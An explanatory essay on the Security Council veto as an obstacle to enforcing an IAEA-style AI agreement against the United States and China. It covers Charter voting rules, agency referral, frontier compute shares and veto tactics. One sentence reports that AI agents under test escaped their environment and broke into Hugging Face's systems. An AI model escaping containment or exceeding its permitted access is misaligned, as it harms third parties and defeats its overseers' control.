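# The Security Council veto and the enforcement of AI agreements against the United States and China

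## How would a complaint about AI reach the Security Council?

An international AI agency would set rules for advanced artificial intelligence, inspect whether states follow them and report those that do not. No such agency exists yet, but many proposals model it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, whose inspectors check that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. If IAEA inspectors find a state cheating, they report to the agency's governing board, which can report the state to the United Nations Security Council. The Council can then order sanctions or authorise force.

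The idea of copying this for AI entered general debate in spring 2023. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recounts how three founders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an IAEA for work on superintelligence, and how the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon supported the idea. Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, called that July's UN meetings in Geneva a chance to begin building such an agency. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and judged that nuclear models appear dominant among proposals about catastrophic and security risks. Hatz also surveys critics of the analogy, who object that AI is a general-purpose technology, hard to detect and largely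 in private hands. These objections mostly concern whether inspectors could find a violation, while the veto raises a separate difficulty after they have found one.

The rules would apply mainly to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) defines frontier models as those trained with more computing power than any before them, which may also pose significant risks to national security. At the time, 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) had emerged as a common threshold for extra scrutiny, and it was expected to rise. A model at the frontier one year may therefore be well behind it two years later.

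### The Council and its powers

The Security Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and the General Assembly, where every UN member has a seat, elects the other ten for two-year terms. Under Article 24 of the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, member states give the Council primary responsibility for international peace and agree that it acts on their behalf. Under Article 25, they agree to accept and carry out its decisions. This differs from nearly every other international body because the obligation covers states that are not on the Council and states that voted against the decision.

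The Council's strongest powers are in Chapter VII of the Charter. To use them, it must first find under Article 39 that something threatens the peace or has already broken it, or that a state has committed aggression. It may then order measures short of armed force under Article 41, such as cutting economic relations, transport, communications and diplomatic ties. The article's list is open-ended, and an embargo on AI chips would qualify. If the Council considers such measures inadequate, Article 42 allows it to authorise action by air, sea or land forces.

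Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, describes the Charter as technology-neutral because its key provisions concern effects rather than particular means (*Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change*, 2026). The study adds that the phrase "other means of communication" in Article 41 offers at least textual support for measures against digital networks.

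The Council has no customs officers or army. After it passes a sanctions resolution, each member state must put the sanctions into effect at home and report to the UN on how it has done so (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*).

### Nine votes, and no permanent member against

Article 27(3) of the Charter governs every Council decision that is not procedural. A resolution passes if at least nine of the fifteen members vote for it and no permanent member votes against it. The article requires "the concurring votes of the permanent members" and does not use the word "veto".

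Since its early years, the Council has allowed resolutions to pass when a permanent member abstains, although that phrase, read literally, would require all five to vote yes. The abstention does not count towards the nine votes a resolution needs. South Africa challenged this practice, arguing that a resolution on Namibia was invalid because two permanent members had abstained. The International Court of Justice rejected the argument in 1971 because the Council had consistently treated abstention as no bar to a resolution and UN members had generally accepted this.

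The difference between abstaining and voting no mattered in March 2011, when the Council authorised force in Libya by ten votes to none, with five abstentions, including those of China and Russia. A no vote from either would have defeated the resolution, even if the other fourteen members had all voted yes. A resolution can also fail without a veto if fewer than nine members support it.

A permanent member can still vote on sanctions when it is the one accused. Article 27(3) requires a party to a dispute to abstain from decisions about peaceful settlement, but not from decisions under Chapter VII, which include sanctions.

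### The nuclear route, step by step

The nuclear procedure begins with routine inspection. IAEA inspectors account for a country's nuclear material and use seals and cameras to watch it between visits. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a paper on the governance of AI models that anyone can download, Gomes (2026) stresses that most inspections follow a programme based on the type of facility and the amount of material it holds, rather than responding to suspicion. The agency can call for a special inspection when it doesn't have enough information to do its job.

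Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, inspectors who find a breach report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The Board has 35 member states. According to Wasil and colleagues, 13 of the seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the General Conference, the assembly of all the agency's members, elects the other 22. The Board decides most questions by a simple majority of those present and voting, and no state has a veto. The United States or China could therefore lose a Board vote on its own conduct, whereas either could use its veto in the Security Council.

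When the Board finds a state in non-compliance, it calls on the state to remedy the breach at once. It also reports the breach to the agency's members, the General Assembly and the Security Council. The report to the Council is known as a referral. The Board does not need proof of a weapons programme. Under the standard inspection agreement for states without nuclear weapons, it can also report a state when the agency cannot verify that nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use. A government that shuts out inspectors may therefore be referred to the Council for that reason alone.

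The IAEA has few penalties of its own. If a state fails to correct a breach within a reasonable time, the Board may curtail or suspend the assistance that the agency or its members provide, and may ask for the return of materials and equipment. The General Conference may suspend a persistent violator's membership rights, on the Board's recommendation and by a two-thirds vote. These measures hurt a country that depends on nuclear aid but would hardly affect one with a large nuclear industry of its own. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, says that the IAEA does not punish or discipline states at all, and that enforcement often depends on the preferences of individual nations, especially the superpowers. Suspension is a punishment of a sort, but the IAEA has no penalty that might stop a determined government.

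The matter is then left to the Security Council, but a referral does not oblige it to act. It may debate the case, demand cooperation, order sanctions, or do nothing. The case of Iran's nuclear programme went from inspection to sanctions in the 2000s. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, modelled on the IAEA, also turns to the Council when a case calls for serious penalties.

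### What the AI proposals copy

Like the IAEA, Belfield's International AI Agency would develop safety standards, monitor and inspect, and promote research and shared benefits. Its inspectors would examine the largest data centres. Belfield answers the objection that software is too intangible to inspect by pointing to the equipment that training requires. If the trends of 2024 continued, a frontier training run in 2030 would need tens of millions of advanced chips and about five gigawatts of electricity, as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce. Monitoring could begin with remote cryptographic checks that show whether chips are in use without revealing what they are computing, and on-site audits could follow.

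Belfield models the penalty, however, on the Non-Proliferation Treaty's restrictions on nuclear exports to states that do not accept IAEA safeguards. A "Secure Chips Agreement" would similarly restrict exports of the most advanced AI chips, and a state that failed the agency's checks could not import them. The exporting countries would apply this penalty themselves, so it would not need a Council vote. Belfield also thinks an agency made up of US allies, without China, is more likely than one that includes China. If so, China would be outside the inspection system from the start.

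Robinson's plan, published in *International Affairs* in 2025, gives the United States and China the central role. As Gomes summarises it, Robinson wants the United Nations to convene the agency under a new "Grand Bargain", and wants the two powers to open negotiations at once so that a first version exists by 2028. Robinson models it on the IAEA's modest beginnings, with perhaps 70 staff at first, a director general and a board of governors. This is the structure of a referral system, in which the board can find that a state has broken the rules, but having a board does not settle who would act on the finding.

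Gomes's proposal follows the nuclear chain most closely. It starts with attestation, in which a chip produces a signed record of its use. States would have to report the computing power used in training, the model's type and size, the completion of safety tests and the limits on the model's use. A missing report, an unexplained pattern of computing, a credible complaint from a third party or a training run above an agreed threshold would lead to closer scrutiny.

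The penalties then rise in stages. A first breach would lead to compulsory repairs and more monitoring. A state that persisted would lose its certification, and with it some of its ability to connect to computing systems inside the regime. For serious or repeated violations, Gomes proposes referral to "a multilateral enforcement body", mirroring the IAEA Board's power to report to the Security Council and the General Assembly. Participating states might respond by imposing export controls or cutting off access to shared computing power.

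Gomes does not name the enforcement body or say how it would vote, so it is unclear whether the veto would apply. If the body is the Security Council, the permanent members can veto its decisions. If it is new, its founders would have to persuade the United States and China to accept a body that could rule against them, which is a much harder negotiation than the word "mirroring" suggests. Gomes does acknowledge that the agency could not impose export controls itself and would depend on states acting together. That is realistic, but it does not solve the problem, because the accused state may be among those best placed to withhold chips.

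### Would the Council call it a threat to the peace?

Before voting on sanctions, the Security Council would have to make an Article 39 finding, and even a well-documented breach of an AI treaty would not automatically justify one. Suppose a state secretly trained a model above an agreed limit in an undeclared data centre. It would clearly have broken the treaty, but whether it had also threatened the peace would depend on what the model could do and what the government meant to do with it. The Council could learn little about either from a log of chip use.

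The Council has considerable freedom to decide what counts as a threat to international peace and security. Security Council Report calls these determinations, made under Article 39 of the Charter, fundamentally political and not strictly legal, and notes that the Council has looked beyond armed violence before, for example in its treatment of public health emergencies. The Council could therefore find that an AI case is such a threat without any change to the Charter. Nuclear cases have stronger precedent, because the Council declared in January 1992 that the spread of weapons of mass destruction is itself a threat to international peace and security, and later Councils could build on that. AI referrals would have no comparable body of practice to draw on.

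*The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict: Aware but Unwired*, a 2026 study from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, concludes that the implications of AI for deciding what counts as a threat under Article 39 "remain underdeveloped". It identifies four other practical gaps: the Council lacks regular access to technical expertise, considers AI unevenly in its work on particular countries, has trouble establishing who is responsible for AI-related harm, and has fallen behind the rest of the UN in using AI for its own work. Two of these gaps would directly affect a referral, because members without technical advice would struggle to judge an inspector's report, and a government could blame a private company for whatever the inspectors had found.

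NYU CIC recommends that the Council use its existing mechanisms to clarify how AI relates to Article 39. A dedicated AI body or agenda item would need a consensus that the permanent members don't have, and NYU CIC expects those developing military AI to resist its regulation. The Council's recent activity has been cautious. On September 2, 2026, it held an informal dialogue on practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflict. Deciding when a state's AI programme endangers others would go well beyond that.

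Security Council members disagree about whether AI governance is the Council's business. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) found them divided over the Council's role in AI-related threats. On December 31, 2025, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement on AI and international security. France was the only permanent member to join. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, notes that the statement took no direct position on AI governance. She attributes its careful language to disagreement among UN members over whether the Council should have any role in governing AI.

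An Article 39 finding is a substantive decision, so a permanent member can veto both the finding and the sanctions that would follow from it. This is the basis of the veto objection to an AI agency on the nuclear model. The United States and China lead the development of frontier AI, and either could veto any Council measure against itself. According to the objection, an agency whose last resort is referral to the Council would therefore have no way to enforce its rules against the two states that most need to follow them.

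## Do the states that build frontier AI hold the veto?

The veto objection holds only if the countries building the most capable AI can also block Security Council resolutions. The United States and China can, and together they account for nearly all frontier development. Several countries that supply their chips have no veto, and Taiwan, which makes most of the most advanced chips, is not a UN member.

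### Computing power

Training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, so where those chips are is a fair guide to who could train one. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates national shares from customs records. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, counting the chips China makes itself. All other countries combined received about 18%.

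Ownership of AI computing power is just as concentrated. Epoch AI found that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies together held just over 5%, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

The 5% figure leaves out chips smuggled past American export controls. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip used as a common unit) by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, so China's real share is quite uncertain. Domestic production is unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% in 2028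 if it cannot get foreign memory chips.

### Models and companies

China does much better on models than one would expect from its chips. Stanford University's annual AI Index counts the "notable" models that each country produces, those with unusual influence or technical importance. Data Party THU, in *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape*, lists 50 such models from the United States in 2025, 31 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France and Britain. The United States and China therefore produced 81 of the 89. OpenAI released 19, Google 12, the Chinese company Alibaba 11 and Anthropic seven. The Next Web (2026) puts China's total at 30, double that of the year before.

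Financial comparisons are less reliable. The Next Web reports private AI investment of $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China in 2025, but these figures leave out state funding, which pays for much of China's AI work. Chatham House, a research institute in London, cites a projection of $98 billion for all Chinese AI investment that year. Revenue may be a better guide to commercial strength. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

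Chinese models are nonetheless close behind. According to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), American and Chinese models have traded the lead in performance rankings several times since early 2025, and in March 2026 Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7%. Test scores can understate differences on long and difficult tasks, and by December 2026 the best Chinese models were some months behind the strongest public American ones. That lag is still short compared with the time it takes to negotiate a treaty. If an agreement held back only American companies, China could take the lead before anyone had settled a complaint, so an AI agency would need to bind both countries.

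### Britain, France and Russia

The other three permanent members also have a veto but develop far less AI. Britain plays a larger part in the field than its single notable model suggests, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, though its parent company is American. The British government also runs the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. Chatham House points out that the institute's initial budget of £100 million over two years is less than major private laboratories spend in a week.

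France is home to Mistral, the best-known European developer of large models. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, President Emmanuel Macron said France intended to take part in the race to develop frontier models, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He also wanted every region to build its own computing power and be able to audit the systems it uses.

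Russia does not appear in the 2025 count of notable models. Its companies build chatbots for the home market, but it isn't a serious competitor at the frontier. It could still veto measures against any state it wanted to protect, so it would have far more influence over enforcement than over the technology.

### Developers and suppliers without a veto

South Korea is the leading developer of notable models outside the United States and China, and its companies Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. Japan supplies chemicals and equipment for chip factories. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits. Israel designs chips and networking hardware, much of it for Nvidia. The United Arab Emirates trains its own models and is building very large data centres with American companies. India has a government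 programme to develop domestic models.

None of these states has a veto. Each can at most hold one of the ten elected seats, as South Korea did in 2024 and 2025, and an elected member cannot defeat a resolution alone. The Council could therefore punish any of them for breaking AI rules if no permanent member vetoed the resolution.

The suppliers do have power that does not depend on the Council, because neither the United States nor China can build frontier AI without imports. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to semiconductor supply shocks.

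Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Yet Taiwan has had no place in the UN since 1971, when the General Assembly gave China's seat to the government in Beijing. Because Taiwan is not a UN member, it can't vote on resolutions, and the Charter does not oblige it to carry out the Council's decisions. If the Council ordered an embargo on AI chips, Taiwan would be free to choose whether to join. It might well do so, since it banned trade with North Korea in 2017 in line with UN sanctions.

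Inspections in Taiwan would also need a special arrangement. The IAEA has continued to inspect Taiwan's nuclear facilities under an agreement that includes the United States. An AI agency could copy this, though Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and would probably resist any wording that treated it as a state.

### What would weaken the premise

The premise would be weaker if dangerous AI became much cheaper to build, and some evidence suggests this is happening. The AI Index reports that a model called OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Its developers achieved this largely by selecting and cleaning the training data. Several benchmarks don't measure all of a model's abilities, and OLMo is also American, but other countries can use the same methods.

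How much this matters depends on what the rules cover. A country that can cheaply reproduce last year's best model is still behind the frontier, but that model may be as dangerous as when it was new. If a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, it will still be able to after better models appear, and each year more countries will be able to build one like it. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) counts systems trained with more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. This cutoff is a thousandth of the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold that regulators were discussing in 2024, and training a system at that level is well within the budget of most governments.

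Chips could also spread more widely. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that by 2031 China will have about 15% of the world's AI computing power, Europe about 5% and other countries outside the United States about 11%, which would still leave the United States with more than two thirds. Some rankings already place the Gulf states much higher, but Voronoi's (2025) probably includes planned sites. It credits the United Arab Emirates with the equivalent of more than 23 million H100s, which can't all be working hardware because the AI Index puts the total for the whole world at 17.1 million. American companies will run many of the data centres built abroad, which would give Washington a reason to defend the host country if inspectors found a breach there.

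Released models spread faster than chips. Reuters reports in *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026) that Chinese AI products have gained users around the world, partly because they cost less than American ones. Anyone who can download a model can modify it without the equipment needed to train it from scratch.

All of these changes would increase the number of states that an AI agency has to monitor, and most of the new ones would have no veto. Referral to the Council would then cover more of the problem than it does today. It would still not cover the United States or China, and that part of the objection would lose its force only if one of them fell well behind in frontier AI.

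### What Washington and Beijing say about being bound

On September 23, 2026, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, as Stanciuc reported in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026). In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face addressed the Council. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and for a way to verify that states keep their commitments.

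France had called the meeting, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared AI to the atom, which the international community had also had to regulate. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council...* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that the United States rejected the idea, with White House science adviser Michael Kratsios saying that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI "with new global governance structure". President Donald Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that he rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, Xinhua reported.

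China's ambassador, Fu Cong, was friendlier to the UN. He supported it as the main channel for governing AI and called for a global framework based on broad consensus, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). Fu also promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new intergovernmental body in Shanghai that China had proposed, and defended each country's right to choose its own AI technology.

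Britain and Russia also disagreed. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, wanted one set of global standards and planned to pursue them when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Russia's deputy ambassador argued that each state should set its own controls and that international dialogue must rest on consensus, as 尚 and 谭 reported in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026). The permanent members therefore had not agreed on whether there should be common rules, let alone on punishing those who break them.

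The Council returned to the subject on November 24 in an open debate on resolving conflicts during rapid technological change. António Guterres asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of verifying risks, with "credible and independent oversight". According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he added that the countries with the greatest AI capabilities carry the greatest responsibility. ANI's *India Calls for Human Oversight in AI Use During Armed Conflicts* (2026) reports that India, which has no veto, called for human oversight of AI in armed conflict.

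Fu again supported the UN's role, but with conditions that would make enforcement difficult. In Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026), Fu warned against "erecting technological barriers" and against defining national security too broadly. An embargo on AI chips, the obvious penalty for a serious breach, is a technological barrier imposed for security reasons. Fu also opposed using a technological advantage to interfere in other states' internal affairs, and a government could easily describe an unwelcome inspection as interference of this kind.

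There was some practical progress that month, but little of it concerned enforcement. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) records that a new informal expert group on technology, peace and security met for the first time on November 18, which may help with the Council's lack of technical advice. In Geneva, about 100 countries tried and failed to open negotiations on a binding agreement about lethal autonomous weapons.

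*From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes the United States and China as answering France "from opposite positions" in September. It also mentions a narrow deal between them on AI incidents. The two were far apart on whether the UN should help to govern AI, but they are much closer on enforcement. A government can join talks and help to write standards without letting inspectors into its data centres, and it can admit inspectors without agreeing to accept a penalty it voted against. China has endorsed talks and standards on the condition of broad consensus, which would give it considerable power to block rules it disliked. It can also support the UN as the main channel at little risk to itself, because it could veto any Security Council sanctions against it.

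Chatham House considers enforceable agreements currently politically untenable for both countries. It argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its industry by treaty when it could regulate at home, and that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights (the parameters of a trained model) and training processes. The point about China is persuasive for inspections that require such access, but less so for Belfield's proposed checks on chips, which would not reveal what the chips were computing. China might accept these checks and still refuse to be punished for any violations they revealed. Chatham House thinks a durable system may emerge only in response to a crisis, when doing nothing has become worse than cooperating.

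## How can a permanent member stop action against itself?

### The objection as an argument

The veto objection rests on five claims:

1. An agreement on frontier AI must restrain the United States and China, because they build nearly all of it.
2. Restraining a government that wants to break the rules takes a credible penalty.
3. An agency on the nuclear model has no serious penalty of its own and relies on the Security Council to impose one.
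4. The Council cannot impose a penalty if a permanent member votes against it.
5. The United States and China are permanent members, and each would vote against a penalty on itself.

If all five are true, an AI agency on the nuclear model could not punish either country, so it could not restrain one whose government had decided to break the rules. The agency might still detect the breach and make it public.

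The need for a penalty is the most debatable of these claims. *The Closing Window* (2026) supports it, arguing that states will probably restrain themselves only if they expect others to detect a violation and respond. It adds that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably be worried enough to enforce the agreement. That seems right when another country commits the violation. But a government that breaks the agreement has presumably stopped worrying, or worries more about losing the race, and here that government can veto action against itself.

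Great powers sometimes keep agreements that nobody can enforce. New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, had a joint commission that decided by consensus, so neither side could be outvoted. Wasil and colleagues recount that Russia halted inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation the next year, yet both governments said they would stay within the treaty's limits. Each had reason to fear that if it exceeded the limits, the other would build more weapons too. Fear of retaliation could also restrain the United States and China, but it would work less well if one secret training run could give a country a lasting lead, because retaliation might come too late.

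Writers on AI usually make the veto objection in passing. *Who watches the watchers*, an essay on proposals for an "IAEA for AI", puts it most directly: "Verification distributes the power to see, not the power to enforce." The essay draws on a study of 128 arms-control agreements, which found that inspection powers and reporting burdens tend to rise together while states' ability to contest a finding lags behind. The essay also calls the veto a ceiling on what fair inspection can achieve, but it bases this claim on how the Council works, since the data only cover who carries the burden of inspection.

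*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes a veto different from the Council's, a formal power for researchers and affected communities to stop military uses of AI research. Its appendix on nuclear governance notes that states with nuclear weapons or Council vetoes can shield themselves and their allies from referral and sanctions. It recommends that AI governance prevent this but doesn't explain how. The same appendix says that nuclear violations brought sanctions automatically and that no single state could shield a violator. Both claims are wrong because the Council can ignore a referral and one permanent member can defeat any sanctions resolution.

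The complaint that the veto paralyses the Security Council is much older than AI. Chesterman (2025), in *Untied Nations?*, counts it among the familiar criticisms and thinks a deeper problem is whether states still want a legal order built around the Council.

### Voting no, or threatening to

The simplest way for a permanent member to block a resolution is to vote against it. It doesn't have to give a reason, and no court or other UN body can overturn the vote. The sponsors may resubmit the draft, but the member can veto it again.

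A permanent member can often stop action just by threatening a veto. Council members negotiate drafts in private before a vote, and if a permanent member says it will vote no, the sponsors may weaken the text or drop it. The official list of vetoes therefore leaves out many cases where the veto decided the outcome. For example, the Council never voted on a draft condemning the American and British invasion of Iraq in 2003, presumably because both countries would have vetoed it. An inspector's report against the United States or China could likewise lead to private talks but no vote.

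### Disputing what counts as procedure

Permanent members have no veto over procedural questions, such as adding an item to the agenda or inviting someone to speak. Any nine members can decide these questions under Article 27(2) of the Charter. Neither the United States nor China could therefore veto a Council discussion of its own breach, and nine members could invite the head of an AI agency to present the evidence in public.

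An accused state can still try to keep its critics from getting nine votes, or persuade them that a meeting is not worth the dispute. In May 2020 the United States asked for an open meeting on China's plan to impose a security law on Hong Kong. China objected, and Council members discussed the plan only informally and in private.

The accused can also argue that a proposed step is not procedural. During the Charter negotiations in 1945, the great powers declared that the veto would apply when the Council voted to settle such disagreements. A permanent member could therefore veto the finding that a question was procedural, and then veto the proposal itself. Diplomats call this the double veto. The Soviet Union used it in 1948 to stop the Council from setting up a subcommittee to hear evidence about the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia.

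The tactic does not always work. In 1959 the Council's president ruled that creating a subcommittee on Laos was procedural, and the Council created it over a Soviet no vote. But lawyers now generally regard a decision to open an investigation as substantive. If a permanent member shut out the AI agency's inspectors, the Council could hear complaints but could not send its own investigators without that member's consent.

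### Refusing consensus in a sanctions committee

When the Council imposes sanctions, it usually creates a committee to run them. The committee includes all fifteen Council members and decides by consensus, so any member can keep a company or person off the sanctions list.

The Council might adopt a general rule, such as a ban on supplying chips to any developer that exceeded an agreed computing limit. A permanent member might let the rule pass because it named nobody. That member could later refuse to list its own company under it, in a closed meeting and with little public explanation.

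Sanctions also need people to monitor whether states apply them, and a permanent member can veto decisions about this monitoring. Euronews' *Russia, China block US push to maintain UN oversight of Iran sanctions* (2026) reports that Russia and China vetoed an American-backed resolution to continue that oversight in September. They were protecting Iran, but either could use its veto in the same way to protect one of its own companies.

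### Pressing the agency not to refer

A permanent member would do even better to keep the case from reaching the Council. It would very likely have a seat on the AI agency's board, since the agency would probably reserve places for the leading AI countries, as the IAEA does for the leading nuclear ones. If the board were like the IAEA's, the member would have no veto there and would have to persuade other governments. If all 35 members voted, it would need 18 votes, including its own, to defeat a finding against it, and abstentions would lower that number. Many of the other members would depend on it for trade, military protection or access to chips.

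A permanent member could also put pressure on the agency. In September 1982, the United States walked out of the IAEA's General Conference after delegates rejected Israel's credentials. It suspended its participation and payments, and returned the next year after the IAEA assured it that Israel remained a full member. The United States is the IAEA's largest funder, and an AI agency would probably depend on it even more, since American companies own most of the computing power that inspectors would have to examine.

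A permanent member can lose its seat on another organisation's governing body, as Russia did in November 2023 when it failed to win re-election to the executive council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The United States concluded in 2024 that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. Even without Russia on the council, Wasil noted in November 2024, the organisation had opened no official inquiry into the alleged violations.

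Some designs would give the two countries a veto within the agency itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, creates an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. Each could veto decisions by the treaty's technical body, and any new initiative by the Executive Council would need consensus. A case against either country might therefore never leave the agency. The drafters expect the two governments to also verify and enforce the agreement through their own parallel efforts. They accept that permanent members of the Security Council will join only if the treaty serves their security and economic interests, which probably explains why it gives the two powers vetoes.

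### Refusing to amend the Charter

Removing the veto would require an amendment to the UN Charter. Under Article 108, two thirds of the General Assembly must adopt the amendment and two thirds of UN members must ratify it, including all five permanent members. A permanent member can therefore block the amendment by not ratifying it, even if every other member votes for it in the Assembly.

Permanent members have accepted changes they first opposed. In 1963, France and the Soviet Union voted against enlarging the Council from eleven members to fifteen, and the United States and Britain abstained, yet all four had ratified the amendment by 1965. But the amendment gave seats to other countries without taking any decision-making power from the permanent members. In *Sovereignty and Coercion*, Koechler (2025) calls the long dispute over their privileges a "statutory stalemate" that continues today,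 despite objections from the Philippines and Indonesia in the UN's early years, then Libya, and now Turkey.

### Why the duty to abstain does not help

The Charter requires any party to a dispute, including a permanent member, to abstain from voting, but only on decisions about peaceful settlement, under Chapter VI or through regional organisations. For example, if the Council proposed terms for settling a dispute between China and Japan, China would have to abstain.

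The exception for Chapter VII was deliberate. In the negotiations before the UN's founding, the United States and Britain wanted a state involved in a dispute to lose its vote even when the Council was considering enforcement. The Soviet Union wanted no such limit on the veto. The three countries compromised by requiring parties to a dispute to abstain only on decisions about peaceful settlement.

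States have mostly ignored even this limited duty since 1960. Members observed it in about a dozen cases between 1946 and 1960. Argentina cited it in 1960 when it abstained on a resolution about Israel's abduction of the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann from Buenos Aires. In 1976, France vetoed a resolution about its own referendum on the island of Mayotte, and when other members objected, it replied that the Council had long allowed states to vote in such situations. Russia vetoed a draft on its annexation of Crimea in March 2014, although the text used the language of Chapter VI and referred to a dispute. In February 2022, Russia vetoed a draft deploring its invasion of Ukraine, and Norway pointed out only after the vote that Russia should have abstained.

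The rule's wording leaves much room for evasion. It applies to a "dispute" but not to a "situation", and only to a state that is a "party". The International Court of Justice held in 1971 that the Council must first determine that a dispute exists and which members are parties to it. The accused state could claim a veto over that determination, although the Council has never formally tested the point. To enforce the rule, the other permanent members would also have to disregard the accused state's no vote, knowing that others might later disregard theirs.

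A revived duty to abstain would be most useful for investigations, because the Council can investigate a dispute under Chapter VI, and the accused would then have to abstain. An AI agency would already have inspectors, so a Council investigation would help mainly when a state had refused to let them in. The accused could still veto any sanctions that followed.

### A worked example

Suppose a treaty forbids training any model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations unless the AI agency has approved the safety plan. Each government must make sure that companies in its territory obey. The agency's records of chip use show that a company in a permanent member's territory used about 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations to train a single model without approval. The government replies that the company ran several smaller experiments, and refuses to let inspectors see the logs.

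The agency's board finds the state in non-compliance by 22 votes to eight, with five abstentions, and refers the case to the Security Council. Nine Council members vote to put the case on the agenda, a step the state cannot veto, and the agency's director presents the evidence.

Several members then submit a draft resolution under Chapter VII. It declares the unapproved training a threat to international peace, orders the government to admit inspectors, and forbids all states to supply the company with advanced chips until it complies. Fourteen members vote for the draft, including the other four permanent members, but it fails because the accused state votes no.

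The board's finding still stands, and other countries can restrict their own trade with the company, but none of them has to. The company can keep the model, sell access to it and use it to develop the next one. The referral may well have taken months, and the company could have trained a successor in that time.

The outcome would be different if the company were in South Korea, in a year when South Korea had an elected seat. With the same evidence, offence and votes, the resolution would pass despite South Korea's no vote, because the fourteen votes in favour are five more than it needs. Every UN member, including South Korea, would then have to apply the embargo.

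The sponsors could reword the resolution to name the company and leave out the government, but this would still be a substantive decision, so the veto would apply. They might instead recommend a settlement under Chapter VI, where the accused state ought to abstain, but it would probably vote anyway, and a recommendation would not oblige anyone to stop selling chips. Or they might ban sales to all developers that exceed the limit, without naming any, and hope that the accused state abstains, but even then it could keep its company off the list in the sanctions committee.

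### Nicaragua against the United States, 1986

In 1986 the United States used its veto to block a call for it to obey a legal ruling. On June 27 the International Court of Justice had ruled that the United States had broken international law by arming and training the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and by mining Nicaraguan harbours. The United States had already withdrawn from the proceedings, arguing that the Court had no jurisdiction.

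Nicaragua went to the Security Council in July. A draft resolution asked all states, among other things, not to support political, economic or military action that could obstruct the Contadora group of Latin American governments, which was trying to negotiate peace. On July 31, eleven members voted for the draft and the United States vetoed it. France, Britain and Thailand abstained, according to Vereinte Nationen, a German journal on the UN.

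Nicaragua tried again in the autumn. In a *Letter dated 17 October 1986 from the Permanent Representative of Nicaragua*, Nora Astorga asked for an emergency meeting under Article 94 of the Charter. That article lets a state turn to the Council when its opponent fails to carry out a judgment of the Court, and the Council may then make recommendations or decide on measures. Article 94 is in Chapter XIV, which the rule on abstention does not mention.

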